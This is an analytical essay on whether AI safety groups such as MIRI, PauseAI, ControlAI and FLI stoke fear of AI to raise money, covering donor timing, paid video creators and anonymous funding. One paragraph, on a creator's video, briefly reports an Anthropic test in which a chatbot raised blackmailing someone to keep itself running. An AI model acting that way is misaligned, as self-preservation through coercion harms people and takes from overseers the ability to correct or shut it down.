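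Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accepts that many groups warning about AI have plenty of money and deserve skepticism. But Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the accusation for their own ends. Leamer's position at Build American AI fits this argument, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

Private statements would be good evidence of what leaders believe, but outsiders rarely see them. Actions that require personal sacrifice are a partial substitute. Soares says he has stopped saving for retirement because AI could cause human extinction within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (2026). But outsiders can't easily check this, and saying it publicly also raises alarm.

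The sacrifice is clearer when someone gives up money. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it. Refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. These choices are strong evidence that both men believed what they said, but not of how either would write a fundraising letter.

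Alexander mainly defends the heads of AI companies, whom critics accuse of exaggerating the danger to promote their products. One of his arguments is that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was already discussing the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic existed. Money can't have prompted a warning that came before it, and the same reasoning can apply to a nonprofit.

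### The order of events at MIRI

MIRI received major support in 2020 and 2021. It began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to communications and policy in 2023. In late 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, more than it had typically held when it ran fundraisers. It did not hold another fundraiser until December 2025, its first in six years.

MIRI therefore turned to public alarm when it needed donations less than usual. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, in which a charity runs short of money and starts to frighten people. The change also put MIRI's income at greater risk than continuing its research would have, because donors to the research might not pay for a campaign. MIRI warned in 2024 that it would have to scale back its ambitions if the new work proved harder to fund.

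The order of events fits sincere belief better, but it doesn't rule out money as a motive. MIRI's leaders could have been planning for when its two years of reserves ran out. MIRI had also noticed that its new strategy might be easier to fund. It had given up most of its research, so it needed other work to justify asking for support.

Donors may also have helped MIRI become more alarming without it changing its wording to attract their gifts. People who gave millions in 2020 and 2021 may have shared its growing pessimism, or trusted it to spend the money as it thought best. The timing is also evidence only about why MIRI decided to campaign. MIRI could have made that decision out of conviction and still chosen particular phrases for the 2025 appeal because they would raise money.

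Pressure from donors could also begin after a sincere warning has raised money. MIRI's 2025 appeal brought in 195 new donors, some of whom may have given because they expected AI to kill them. If new research convinced MIRI that the danger was much smaller and it said so, it might lose those donors, and the staff it had hired to campaign would have less to do. Even honest leaders might therefore demand more evidence for good news than for bad news.

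Small donors currently have little power to push MIRI toward alarm, because they provided only 11 percent of its recent income and its reserves would last about three years. The two very large donors have more power, if they want to use it. A better test of donors' influence would be whether MIRI's appeals become milder when its own estimate of the risk falls.

MIRI's history can't show how a group reacts to a sudden loss of income, but two other groups nearly ran out of money, and their appeals differed. After SFF turned it down in 2024, PauseAI US published a pitch that barely mentioned the danger. PauseAI, whose money was due to run out in October 2026, wrote that year about humanity surviving the next few years, a far more alarming message than its cheerful stipend appeal a few months earlier. PauseAI may have used more alarming language because it was short of money, but it was also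 writing for a different audience and asking for far more money.

### Paying video creators

Some organizations now pay other people to spread their warnings about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that ControlAI sponsors established YouTube creators. The videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

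Some sponsors control content more than others. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI helped write the script for a video by the channel Rational Animations, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback on drafts. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, required only that 60 percent of its creators' content during the program be about AI's effects on society, so they could cover workplace automation instead of extinction. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

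FLI is one of the main sources of this money. It has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, less than 3 percent of FLI's 2025 spending. FLI relies heavily on its own reserves, so it can pay for videos that never bring in a donation.

FLI also put $8 million into an advertising campaign in which mothers describe their children's suicides, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about who creates anxiety over AI. The advertisements are alarming, but they aren't about extinction. They might reflect what FLI has learned about persuasion, a real concern for children, or both.

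In one case Huxiu describes, a lobbying firm offered the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The script specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder refused and made a video about the offer in September 2026. The firm wouldn't tell her who was paying, so the offer can't be traced to any AI safety organization.

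The industry's supporters use the same methods. Build American AI pays creators $5,000 for an optimistic post, according to Huxiu. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favored the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers", and that few of them disclosed being paid.

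Creators have their own reason to alarm people, because frightening videos can attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told an audience of creators about one of his that had flopped. It covered a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to keep itself running. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views.

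This is the clearest known example of someone making a warning about AI more alarming because it worked. But the reward was views, not donations, and a single video can't show how much of the increase came from the new title. Sponsors who judge creators by their views could encourage such changes without asking for more alarm.

Small donors can also finance these videos directly. One creator asked the public on Manifund to pay for videos about AI news and politics with a focus on extinction, and mentioned earlier clips that had passed a million views. If alarming videos attract viewers who then donate, the donations could fund more alarming videos, which could attract more donors.

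### What alarm can cost

An organization that repeatedly frightens people may lose their trust. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens to AI safety groups, and none on how much money it costs them. In the closest experiment on AI, readers found a frightening article less credible than a hopeful one, but the experiment did not measure donations.

Ng writes that oil companies spent years creating fear of nuclear power, which held back its development and led to millions of early deaths from the pollution of other fuels. If he is right, exaggerated fear can do great harm to the public. But the oil companies benefited, so his example doesn't suggest that such fear hurts the people who spread it.

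A prediction can more easily damage a group's reputation if it includes a timeframe. MIRI's warning has no date, so the passing of a year can't prove it wrong. PauseAI refers to "the next few years," and if those years pass without a disaster, some donors may stop believing the group, even if it was right about the danger and wrong only about the date.

Donors might also tire of hearing that time is running out. The best evidence, again from outside AI, is only Miller and Krosnick's untested suspicion that urgent letters lose their effect with repetition. MIRI's fundraising deadline in 2025 was its first in six years, so the rush of gifts before it doesn't show how donors would respond to a deadline every winter.

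Warnings about AI could still draw wide public attention in 2026. Fortune (2026) compared the posts of three researchers who left AI companies. Jan Leike's post in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, and Coxon's that September drew more than 100 million within days. People clearly hadn't become too tired of such warnings to notice another one. But views are a poor guide to donations, and Coxon's post appeared after the Hugging Face hack had made the danger seem more real.

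Alarm can also cause political trouble. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That association could make cautious donors and politicians avoid organizations that raise alarm, even though it doesn't show that the book caused the attack.

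### Hidden donors

A group that keeps its donors secret has a harder time answering the accusation that it profits from fear, because outsiders can't check who pays for its warnings or what those donors want. The secrecy can look especially bad if the group demands openness from others. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, which campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent. The group passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs. These political committees can spend without limit on campaign advertising but must normally name their donors.

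PauseAI UK deals in much smaller sums, but depends on anonymous donors for much of its available funding. Its director, Joseph Miller, said this might raise suspicions that an AI company was paying the group to attack a rival, or that an investor was paying it to drive down the industry's share prices. An investor who wanted prices to rise might even pay it to exaggerate how powerful AI is.

Miller's solution hides some donors from the public but not from the organization. Anyone who gives more than £1,000 must provide a name, email address and country. Those who give more than £10,000 must also explain where the money came from, whether they act for anyone else, and whether they have major financial interests in AI. The board then decides whether to accept the gift, and will return it if a donor with such interests tries to influence the group's strategy.

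Miller volunteered for two and a half years before PauseAI UK paid him, and writes that "almost all the short-term financial incentives point strongly against us". He argues that legitimate donors may have good reasons for secrecy, such as not wanting other nonprofits to ask them for money, but admits that hidden donors are embarrassing for a group that wants pausing AI to seem like common sense.

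These checks should catch some of the worst conflicts of interest, but outsiders still have to trust the board. It consists of Miller and three other longtime PauseAI members, so nobody on it is independent of the movement. The checks are also less useful against influence that donors don't intend. An anonymous gift of £50,000 would cover about half of PauseAI UK's annual costs. A director who knows the donor gave out of fear of extinction has a reason to keep talking about it.
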